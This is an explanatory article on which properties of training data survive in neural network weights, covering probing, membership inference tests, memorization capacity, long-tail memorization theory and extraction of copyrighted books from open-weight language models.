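# What Neural Networks Keep and Discard from Their Training Data

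## What it means for a property of the data to survive training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by running the network on a collection of examples, called the dataset, and correcting it after each error. After training, the network responds to a new photograph or question without consulting the dataset, so the examples can influence its answers only through the weights.

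Much of a dataset does not survive training. An image generator trained on a million captioned photographs can usually draw a heron and may reproduce a few of the photographs almost exactly, but it retains no information about what the photographs cost. Knowing which properties survive is important to photographers and publishers who suspect that a company trained on their work, and to auditors who want to know where a model's behavior came from.

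### How examples reach the weights

Training begins with random weights and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output lies from the desired one. For a network that names the species in a bird photograph, the usual loss is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct species. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way against its slope:

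new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The learning rate η is a small number such as 0.001. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and training repeats this step many thousands of times.

An example can change the weights only through the gradient of its loss. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives how one gradient step on a picture *u* changes the network's prediction for another picture, *o*. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities for *o* change by −η × A × K × G, where η is the learning rate. G is the gap between the network's prediction for *u* and the correct label. K measures how similar the network's gradients are at the two pictures, and A is a rescaling that keeps the probabilities for *o* summing to one. If the network already predicts the correct label for *u* with near certainty, G is close to zero and the step changes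 almost nothing. If K is zero, the step has no first-order effect on the prediction for *o*.

Domingos (2020) proved in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* that, as the learning rate shrinks towards zero, a trained model's output on a new input equals its output before training plus a weighted sum over the training examples. An example contributes more if, during training, its gradient was similar to the new input's and the loss was sensitive to the model's output on that example. Domingos concludes that the weights are a superposition of the training examples, which is slightly stronger than the theorem supports because the coefficients in the sum change with each new input. How far the result holds at larger learning rates remains open. The theorem relates a model's output to its training examples but doesn't provide a way to recover them from the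 model.

A property that does not affect the loss therefore cannot directly influence training. The price of a photograph, for example, cannot influence a species classifier unless the pixels or labels carry some information about it. A visible watermark is in the pixels, so it does affect the gradient, but the trained weights may not retain that effect. In the simplest possible classifier, a single layer of weights acts directly on the pixels. Each marked picture changes the weight from a watermark pixel to the answer "heron" in proportion to the correct value (1 for a heron, 0 for any other species) minus the predicted probability of a heron. If the watermark is equally common on all species, this difference is positive for some pictures and negative for others, and the changes roughly cancel over the dataset. If the watermark appears mostly on herons, the changes add up.

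### Pretraining, fine-tuning and distillation

Language models usually learn in stages. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of text, and the loss measures how well the model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Spelling, tone, facts and copyright notices all affect that loss, so the model can learn many properties of the text. Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained weights on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as sample conversations with a helpful assistant.

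Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and learns an addition to it, ΔW = BA, where B has only *r* columns and A only *r* rows. The number *r*, called the rank, limits the update to at most *r* directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) explains that B usually starts at zero, so the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. The restriction affects what the model keeps. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites experiments on instruction data in which models tuned with LoRA stayed closer to their pretrained knowledge, while full fine-tuning fitted the new data more tightly.

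In distillation, one model, the teacher, supplies the training data for another, the student. In the classic form, the student learns to match all the probabilities the teacher assigns, which for a blurred picture might be 70% heron, 25% egret and 5% stork. These probabilities carry information about the teacher that the label "heron" alone would not. In a looser form, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In both forms, the teacher's training data can affect the student even if the student never trained on that data.

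### Recoverable, decodable, or active in behaviour

Suppose a photographer contributes 2,000 of the 10,000 pictures in a bird dataset and stamps each with a small mark in the lower corner. A company trains a network on the dataset. Whether the mark has survived depends on which of three meanings of "survive" we use.

A property of the data may be *recoverable*, meaning that someone with access to the weights or the outputs can get it back. An image generator, for example, may reproduce a watermark from its training images. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion did this with the watermark of the picture agency Getty Images, which sued. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court judge in London, Smith (2025), recorded that the experts on both sides agreed that this happened because the model had trained on images carrying the watermark. They thought the model had probably needed to train on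 many different pictures with the watermark, since training on one picture repeated many times would have made it memorize the whole picture. From version 1.2, the training data excluded images that a filter rated more than 50% likely to have a watermark, but one expert still expected watermarks in some outputs.

A model can thus reproduce a mark without reproducing any of the photographs that carried it. Whether a model contains its data in the legal sense is a separate question. Smith held that exposure to Getty's works had altered the weights but that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Getty took its copyright claim to the Court of Appeal in 2026, which Pinsent Masons discusses in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

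A species classifier doesn't generate images, so recovering its training images has to start from the weights. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) treats the final weights as equations in which the training examples are the unknowns. Large networks often have more weights than the dataset has numbers, which gives more equations than unknowns. In that theory, however, only the examples on the margin, closest to the boundary between classes, determine the weights. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) instead looks for inputs whose gradients could combine to give the total change in the weights.

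Other methods recover coarser information. *WARP* (2026) estimates only the proportions in which different domains made up the training data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched public web text for documents that best matched a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. A news classifier trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly selected text and an expert benchmark of 88%. The selected documents are substitutes for the original data, and their usefulness for training a similar model does not show that the original model ever saw them.

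The mark may instead be *decodable*. To test this, a researcher freezes the network, runs it on new pictures with and without the mark, records the activations at some layer, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those activations whether a picture has the mark. If the probe is highly accurate on pictures it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the mark.

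A successful probe may show little more than that a property can be decoded. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews how probes can mislead. They extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, and a flexible probe can memorize its own training data. One remedy is to train a second probe on randomized labels and report only the difference in accuracy. For the watermark, the comparison with a random network matters most. A conspicuous mark would probably be readable from an untrained network too, in which case the probe would have detected the mark in the new pictures rather than anything left by training. Even a trained network may not use a property that a probe can decode. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found linguistic properties encoded in models whose task did not need them.

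Finally, the mark may *change behaviour*. To test this, one pastes the mark onto a picture of an egret and checks whether the answer becomes "heron", then removes it from a picture of a heron and checks whether the answer changes. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports this experiment with horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard image collection had a source tag in a corner, which had gone unnoticed. A Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image-recognition system, relied mainly on the tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

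A deep network that the team fine-tuned on the same collection relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely changed its decision. The comparison is imperfect because that network had already been pretrained. Deep networks can also rely on irrelevant features. The same network recognised aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the picture's edge. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) examines another deep network that used Chinese-character watermarks to recognise cartons.

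Researchers can't cut a property such as tone or syntax out of a text, so they intervene on the model's activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a method that erases a property from the activations and measures whether the model gets worse at its task. To show that the model uses the property, the drop in performance must be larger than the drop from erasing the same amount of random information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists this control among the steps of the argument. High probe accuracy did not guarantee that the model used the property.

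The information a probe can read from a network's activations can differ from the information the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments that copied activations between runs of networks that count objects in pictures. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them changed the answer, although probes could read little about the count there.

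Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a truthfulness probe relies on and what affects the model's answers in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's activations into many components and ranked these twice, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Twelve components were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing shared components flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The result covers one model and one task, but it is a reason not to treat a good probe as evidence of how a model behaves.

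### The statistics of a test

Suppose now that the photographer wants to prove that the company trained on the bird pictures. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to rule out, is that the company did not use them. The test also needs a measured quantity, such as the model's loss on the pictures, which training tends to lower. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one measured if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the company is innocent. The false positive rate is how often the tester concludes that the data was used when it was not. If the tester draws that conclusion only when the p-value is 0.01 or below, the false positive rate is at most 1%, provided the p-values are correct.

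A membership inference test's false positive rate is hard to measure because, as Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, it requires the same model trained without the disputed data, which nobody outside the company has. Testers often compare the disputed data with newer material that the model cannot have seen. But this material also differs in subject and style, and the model may predict it less well for that reason alone.

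The photographer can avoid this problem by choosing the mark at random. Before publishing, the photographer draws one mark from 1,000 designs and keeps the other 999 private. An item planted this way is called a canary. Later the photographer ranks all 1,000 designs by the model's loss. If the company never used the pictures, the published design has at most one chance in 1,000 of coming first, whatever the network's architecture or other training data. Zhang and colleagues show more generally that a design drawn from N candidates lands in the top *k* by chance with probability at most *k*/N. This bound holds only if the choice of design influenced nothing else in the training data.

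Accusing someone of training a model on particular data calls for a test with a low false positive rate. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argue for judging tests at false positive rates of 0.1% or less, and found that most earlier tests did poorly at those rates. False positives also add up when many items are tested. A test with a 1% false positive rate, applied to 10,000 photographs that nobody used, will flag about 100 of them. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) presents a way to adjust the results to limit the share of false alarms among the flagged items.

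Many weak signals can also be pooled into a strong one. If training on a picture shifts its score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the shift is far too small to judge any single picture. But the average score of *n* independent pictures shifts by 0.1 × √*n* times its own standard deviation. With 1,000 pictures, the shift is about 3.2 standard deviations, which gives a p-value near 0.0008. Pooling also amplifies bias in the comparison. If the comparison pictures score a tenth of a standard deviation differently because they are newer, the test gives the same p-value even if the model was never trained on the pictures being tested.

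### Three claims an auditor can make

The weakest claim is that *the developer used this data*, which concerns only the contents of the training set. Near-copies are the main difficulty. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that tests frequently flag items that were not in the training set but closely resemble items that were, which a defendant can use to discredit the auditor. Other texts also repeat details from published work. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model whose developer removed every page of the Harry Potter books from the training data. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than an invented alternative name, because of the reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about the books.

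Saying that data changed a model is informative if it means that the model treats other inputs differently from how it would have without the data. Taken literally, the statement adds almost nothing, since any example with a non-zero gradient moves the weights. A developer can admit to using a magazine's archive and still reply that, among billions of documents, it made no difference to the model's behavior.

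One claim about training data is that it caused a model's value, meaning a stable tendency to favour some outcomes or judgments over others. Suppose an assistant regularly puts the protection of wild birds above a farmer's crops, and an auditor attributes this to a nature magazine's essays. The auditor has to show that the tendency came from the essays and not from other text or later fine-tuning. Proof that the developer trained the assistant on the essays is not enough. It may not even be necessary if the assistant was distilled from another model, because the essays could have shaped that model, whose outputs then shaped the assistant.

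Redundancy makes this claim even harder to establish. If thousands of other pages have the same effect as the essays, a model trained without the essays, or without any other single source, may still hold the same value. An auditor who removes one source at a time would then find no cause, even though the sources together produced the value.

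## How much a model memorizes, and which examples

A network's weights have room for only a small part of a large dataset. A language model with 8 billion weights may train on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 for each weight. Most of that text can only make the model slightly better at predicting general things such as grammar and common facts, while a few passages are stored almost word for word. To measure how much the weights can hold, and what they hold, we need a definition of memorization that excludes whatever the model could have worked out without memorizing it.

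### Separating memorization from generalization

If a model's training text includes the question "What is 2^100?" and its 31-digit answer, a model that later answers correctly may have memorized the text or learned to multiply. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use this example to motivate dividing the information a model holds about its dataset into two parts. Generalization is information about the process that produced the data, such as the rules of arithmetic or English. Unintended memorization is the remaining information, which is specific to the dataset.

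The split can be stated in terms of description lengths. Let *x* be a text, θ a reference model that stands for the process behind the data, and θ̂ the trained model under study. H(*x* | θ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of *x* for someone who already has the reference model. H(*x* | θ, θ̂) is the length for someone who has both models. Then:

unintended memorization of *x* = H(*x* | θ) − H(*x* | θ, θ̂)

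No algorithm can compute the shortest description of an arbitrary text, so Morris and colleagues estimate its length by compression. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can store a text in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability a model gives the text, so a model that predicts the text well yields a short code. When both the reference model and the trained model are available, the method uses whichever gives the text the higher probability. If a sentence takes 150 bits with the reference model and 40 with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 110 bits of it. If it takes 160 bits with the trained model, the estimated memorization is zero, because the reference model's code is shorter.

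The estimate depends on the reference. Nobody knows the true process that generates ordinary web text, so the team used models trained on far more of it as the reference. A poor reference would make ordinary skill at predicting English look like memorization.

### Bits per parameter

Random data avoids this problem. Morris and colleagues built datasets of 64-token sequences, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits and has no pattern to learn, so if a trained model can encode it in fewer bits, the saving must be memorization. The team trained GPT-2-style language models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters (weights) on datasets of increasing size and added up the savings.

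Every model with enough capacity memorized the small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorized levelled off at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. The average over 16 model shapes was 3.51 bits per parameter in bf16, which stores each weight in 16 bits, and 3.83 in fp32, which uses 32. Doubling the storage for each weight raised capacity by only 9%. Individual bf16 models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter. All these figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the weights that would store the most.

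At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token. If a good reference model encodes ordinary prose at 3 bits per token, memorizing a 50-token passage exactly takes 150 bits, the average share of about 78,000 tokens. This calculation overstates the capacity available for memorization, because grammar and general knowledge have to fit into the same weights. It also assumes that the 3.6-bit figure, which comes from small models, holds for a model hundreds of times larger.

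*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) adapted the same method and found a much lower constant, about 0.785 bits per parameter. Its models were far smaller, with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Each example consisted of four random tokens and a random label, but only the label counted, so each example was worth 6.8 bits, compared with 704 in the earlier study. Training also included strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and dropout, which randomly switched off a fifth of the units in one part of each layer. It stopped once the loss had not improved for 100 passes through the data, and never ran for more than about 95,000 steps, far fewer than the earlier study's million.

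Weight decay, dropout and early stopping all tend to make random labels harder to memorize. The scoring could also lower the total, because it subtracts bits whenever a model gives the correct label less probability than a uniform guess would. Neither study changed these settings one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Song and Ye describe their figure as storage that the models achieved, not as a limit of the architecture. The number of bits per parameter therefore depends on the training method as well as the type of network, and applying the figure of 3.6 to a commercial model trained differently can give only a rough estimate.

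### When the data exceeds the capacity

Morris and colleagues then repeated their experiment on web text with duplicates removed. Unintended memorization, measured against a strong reference model, rose with the size of the dataset and then fell. Loss on unseen text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern known as double descent. They suggest that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, which produces general rules.

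However, a model may not need a full memory to generalize. Song and Ye trained their small models on division modulo a prime number. Networks trained on this task often fit the training examples long before they get new ones right, a delay called grokking. Some of the smaller models had room to memorize the training labels but generalized at once, so spare capacity alone is not enough to make a model memorize first.

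Song and Ye explain this as a race. For each model size, they measured how many passes through the data a model took to fit random labels and how many it took to generalize on the real task. The time to memorize rose steeply with *f*, the fraction of capacity that the labels would fill:

passes needed to memorize ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 *f*)

This gives about 37 passes when the labels would fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they would fill half. Larger models therefore memorize a given dataset faster. Consistent grokking began near the model size at which memorizing became as fast as generalizing, although that size was typically about 48% larger than the one at which consistent grokking began. The evidence covers tiny models and ten prime numbers. Nobody has made the same comparison for language, where it is harder to tell when a model has generalized.

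As the data outgrows the capacity, it also becomes harder to tell whether a given text was in the training set. Morris and colleagues tested this with the simplest form of membership inference, which flags a text if the model's loss on it is below a cutoff. They scored the test by F1, a combined measure of how many flagged texts were training texts and how many training texts it flagged. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The fitted scaling law is:

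F1 = ½ × (1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (*r* − 33.14)))

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and *r* grows with the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity. The paper prints this ratio inverted, but its constants match its predictions only if *r* increases with dataset size. The score is close to 1 for a tiny dataset and falls towards 0.5 as the dataset grows.

To check the law, the team trained two larger models on datasets chosen to give particular scores.

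| Predicted F1 | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.534 | 0.546 |
| 0.75 | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| 0.95 | 0.980 | 0.959 |

The predictions are good at the ends of the curve and weaker in the middle, where it is steepest. For models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, a group that Morris and colleagues say includes all contemporary language models, the law predicts a score of 0.5, which means that a tester who looks only at the loss on an average passage would do no better than guessing.

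The law describes average examples in text without duplicates, so its prediction is of little use for unusual passages or passages that occur many times. The membership test can also detect training passages that the model cannot reproduce. In some of these experiments, the test scored 0.97 although the model could not reproduce any of the training passages. Models trained on the largest datasets still completed some training passages correctly, but they completed unseen passages at almost the same rate, so those completions were due to generalization.

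### Duplicates and rare examples

A model is more likely to memorize a passage that appears many times in its training data. Each copy produces another gradient step in much the same direction, until the model predicts the passage so well that the gradient almost vanishes. *Reason to Rote* (2025) cites research that found that the number of duplications, the model's capacity, and the length of the prompt all influence verbatim memorization in language models.

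Models can also use capacity to memorize examples that occur only once. Standard image classifiers fitted 95 to 100% of their training labels, including wrong ones, even when they classified only 50 to 80% of new images correctly. For a long time there was no good explanation for this memorization, and machine-learning courses presented it as the opposite of generalization. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that a classifier may need to memorize rare examples to be as accurate as possible.

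Feldman defined the memorization of a label by leaving the example out:

memorization of example *i* = P(model gives *i* its label after training on the whole dataset) − P(model gives *i* its label after training without *i*)

The probabilities are over random choices in training, such as the starting weights. If networks trained with a certain heron picture label it "heron" 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 10% of the time, the score is 0.85. A typical heron picture scores near zero, because networks can learn to label it correctly from the other heron pictures.

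The argument for memorizing starts from the observation that a class contains many kinds of picture, which Feldman calls subpopulations. For herons these might be birds in flight, among reeds, or seen from behind in fog. A few kinds are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution a long tail. A dataset of *n* pictures will contain many kinds only once. If herons in fog make up roughly one in *n* of all bird pictures, more of them will turn up later, and memorizing the single example helps with those. If they are far rarer, memorizing it is useless. A learning method can't tell from the one picture which case applies, so to get the benefit of memorizing the useful examples, it has to memorize the useless ones as well.

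Feldman turned this into a bound on the error. In the simplest version:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong

The constant τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the dataset. Feldman calculated it for a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 subpopulations and *n* = 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/*n*. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and a method that does not fit them has an error roughly 7 percentage points higher than necessary.

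A model has to memorize some wrong labels for the same reason. It can ignore the label on a mislabelled picture of a common kind, because that label conflicts with those of many similar pictures. But if the mislabelled picture is the only one of its kind, no other example shows that the label is wrong, and the model does best to fit the label as long as most labels are right.

The theorem assumes that a model can't predict the labels of many subpopulations until it has trained on an example from them. This assumption has to be tested on real networks and datasets. Measuring the score by leaving out one picture at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 pictures. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For every picture, they compared the networks that had trained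 on it with those that had not.

About 32% of the training pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized pictures were thus somewhat more useful than average, even though they included outliers and mislabelled pictures. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points, which is small given that each removal took out about a third of the dataset.

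Feldman and Zhang found more direct evidence by searching ImageNet for pairs in which a memorized training picture raised accuracy on a particular test picture by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs, involving only 2.9% of the test set. Most of these test pictures depended strongly on just one training picture, and in most pairs the two pictures looked alike. The theory predicts this pattern for one-off members of a rare group.

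To reduce computation, the same team tried training one network on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on random subsets. This method failed to detect the memorized pictures, so most of the memorization must happen in the earlier layers, which compute the representation that the last layer uses.

Later work has extended and questioned the theory. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks. It measured memorization with influence functions, formulas that estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining the model. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, separates an example's influence on its own prediction from its influence on test examples. Nearly all examples in the tail influence their own predictions, but only some influence test examples, so a high memorization score does not show that an example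 was useful. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a second proof, based on information theory, that accurate learning requires memorizing one-off examples. It also cautions that it is unclear how closely such theoretical settings resemble typical datasets, and that memorizing can hurt accuracy when many labels are wrong.

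*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorization by how accurately a network can predict arbitrary labels that are assigned to its training examples and cannot be inferred from the images. This measure did not correlate with Feldman's scores on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. The paper presents this as support for the view that reducing memorization and improving generalization are not directly coupled. Another reading is that the two measures capture different things. Feldman's score is high only if a network trained on the rest of the dataset fails to predict an example's label, so it depends on how well the network generalizes to that example. Predicting an arbitrary label tests only whether the network can distinguish the example from others and store something about it.

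The long-tail argument still gives a good reason why accurate models memorize some rare examples, but it doesn't show that every memorized example improves a model. It also concerns only the memorization of labels, and a classifier can memorize that a foggy picture shows a heron without storing enough detail to reproduce the picture.

### Déjà vu memorization in vision models

Many vision models learn without labels to give similar representations to pictures with similar content. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) test whether such a model remembers particular training pictures by showing it only part of one.

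To test whether a model has memorized a training photograph of a black swan on a lake, a tester crops out a patch of water that doesn't include the bird. The tester computes the model's representation of the patch, finds the most similar representations in a separate set of labelled pictures, and uses their labels to guess what was in the foreground. If the guess is "black swan", the model may have memorized the photograph. But if most patches of water in the dataset come from pictures of black swans, the model could have learned only that general correlation.

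The original version of the test rules this out by training a second model on a separate half of the data. If the second model, which was not trained on the photograph, fails to predict the swan from the water, correlation probably doesn't explain the first model's success. Publicly released models have usually been trained on all the available data, which leaves none for a second model. Kokhlikyan and colleagues instead use a simpler classifier that learns to predict the foreground object from the background alone. The déjà vu score is the model's accuracy on this task minus the classifier's.

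The old and new tests gave similar overall scores on models trained with 300,000 ImageNet pictures. Models trained with VICReg and Barlow Twins memorized about the same amount, and models trained with a third method, DINO, memorized much less. Released versions of these models, trained on all of ImageNet, memorized less than the versions trained on the subset. The researchers suggest that the larger training set made them generalize better. That would fit the language-model results, in which models with the same number of weights memorized less of the average example when trained on more data.

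The test's overall scores are more reliable than its result for any single photograph, because the different ways of estimating what correlation alone could predict agreed on only about 40% of individual photographs. Kokhlikyan and colleagues argue that this test and Feldman's should give similar overall rates for models that generalize well, but a particular photograph can count as memorized under one and not the other.

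They also adapted the test to models trained on captioned pictures. The tester takes a training caption and checks whether the model helps identify objects in the matching picture that the caption alone would not suggest.

### Whole books in open-weight models

Copyright disputes concern particular works, so they get limited use from an average over a dataset. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization book by book in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They chose 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several of the models had trained on. Half were a random sample, and the rest included popular and obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, which makes the Llama models.

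The team divided each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters. For each window, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. One pass over the true text gives the probability of each token after the ones before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole continuation, so the team didn't need to sample repeatedly.

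A continuation counted as memorized if its probability was at least 0.1%. To reach that threshold, a model has to give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87% over fifty consecutive tokens. Coverage is the fraction of a book's characters that fall inside at least one such continuation.

Coverage was very low for most models and most of the books. In Llama 3.1 70B, most books had less than 2%. But the same model had memorized George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely and had 96.3% coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the opening words of *Harry Potter*, the model reproduced nearly all of the book. Raising the required probability shows how firmly each model had memorized a book. The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta.

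| Model and book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

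All three models trained on both books, so a missing book can't explain the differences. Size matters, but so do other training choices. Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B but memorized far less of *Harry Potter*. Within the Llama family, newer models typically memorized more than older ones of similar size.

The most heavily memorized books were often popular ones, probably because websites and other documents repeat their text. The seven largest models all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that appear widely online. A model can also memorize words from a book without training on the book. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that did not train on whole copyrighted books, could still continue a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but these were quotations, including lines from the King James Bible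 and from a speech by Barack Obama.

Duplication is unlikely to explain everything, and Cooper and colleagues say it is not fully understood why models memorize some texts and not others. Coverage also depends on how much of the preceding text the prompt includes. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800 tokens. Low coverage at one prompt length therefore doesn't show that the rest of the book is missing from the weights.

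### Low averages and complete recall

Llama 3.1 70B memorized only about 0.6% of Books3, averaged over random passages. It can still recall nearly all of *1984* because memorization is spread very unevenly across books. If all the books in the collection were the same length, a model could reach the same average by memorizing about 1,200 books completely and nothing else, or by memorizing 0.6% of every book. The average therefore doesn't show how much of an individual author's work the model memorized.

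The capacity estimates also leave room for a few complete books. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model can hold about 252 billion bits. If a novel has 100,000 tokens and each takes 3 bits beyond what general knowledge of English supplies, memorizing the novel uses 300,000 bits, about a millionth of the capacity. Even 1,200 such novels would use less than 0.2%. The model has room for any particular text, even though its capacity is far too small for the whole training set.

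### Near-exact copies and the choice of a baseline

Requiring an exact match misses copies that differ only in a comma or a British spelling. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of including such copies. They added up the probabilities of all continuations that could be turned into the true 50 tokens by inserting, deleting or replacing at most five tokens.

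There are too many variants to check one by one, since replacing just two tokens out of 50 gives more than a trillion. Sampling is also slow, because a reliable estimate can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The team therefore used a search that builds continuations token by token and keeps only the 20 most probable at each step. This search misses some variants, so the total is a lower bound.

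OLMo 2 32B is a useful test case because its developers published its training data. The share of Wikipedia passages counted as memorized rose from 1.42% with exact matching to 2.57% with near-exact matching, while the rate on newer articles that the model could not have trained on stayed close to zero. Exact matching missed more copies in larger models. On *The Great Gatsby*, near-exact matching added 76 passages for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 1,606 for one with 70 billion. Many of these passages differed from the original in details such as the spaces around a dash, perhaps because the model had trained on several editions.

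Looser matching and shorter passages also make it easier to mistake ordinary prediction for memorization. Morris and colleagues argue that reproducing a text does not by itself prove memorization, since a model can be made to output almost anything. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, reply that reproduction is good evidence if the model reproduces training text with a higher probability than comparable text it never trained on. A model asked to repeat a user's paragraph will do so equally well whether or not it trained on that paragraph, so this test provides no evidence of memorization. Both groups need a baseline for what the model could predict without memorization. Morris and colleagues use a reference model, while Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues use the comparable text.

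The baseline makes a large difference for short passages. OLMo 2 32B exactly reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and for 1.84% of passages from newer articles, which served as the baseline, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary prediction. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one success on newer articles involved text that was in the training data after all.

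To set a baseline for a whole book, Cooper and colleagues compared it with a later book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. They removed any older material that the later book quoted, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, their comparison for *The Hunger Games*. The highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any remaining passage became the threshold for the earlier book. These thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, far below the 0.1% threshold in the earlier study of books. By this standard, the model had memorized almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, compared with 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. All four books were in its training data.

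Each threshold comes from a single comparison book, so it has no guaranteed false positive rate, and a comparison book that was unusually hard to predict would make the threshold too low. When each threshold was raised by a factor of 100,000, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* was still above it, so most of that result doesn't depend on the exact cutoff.

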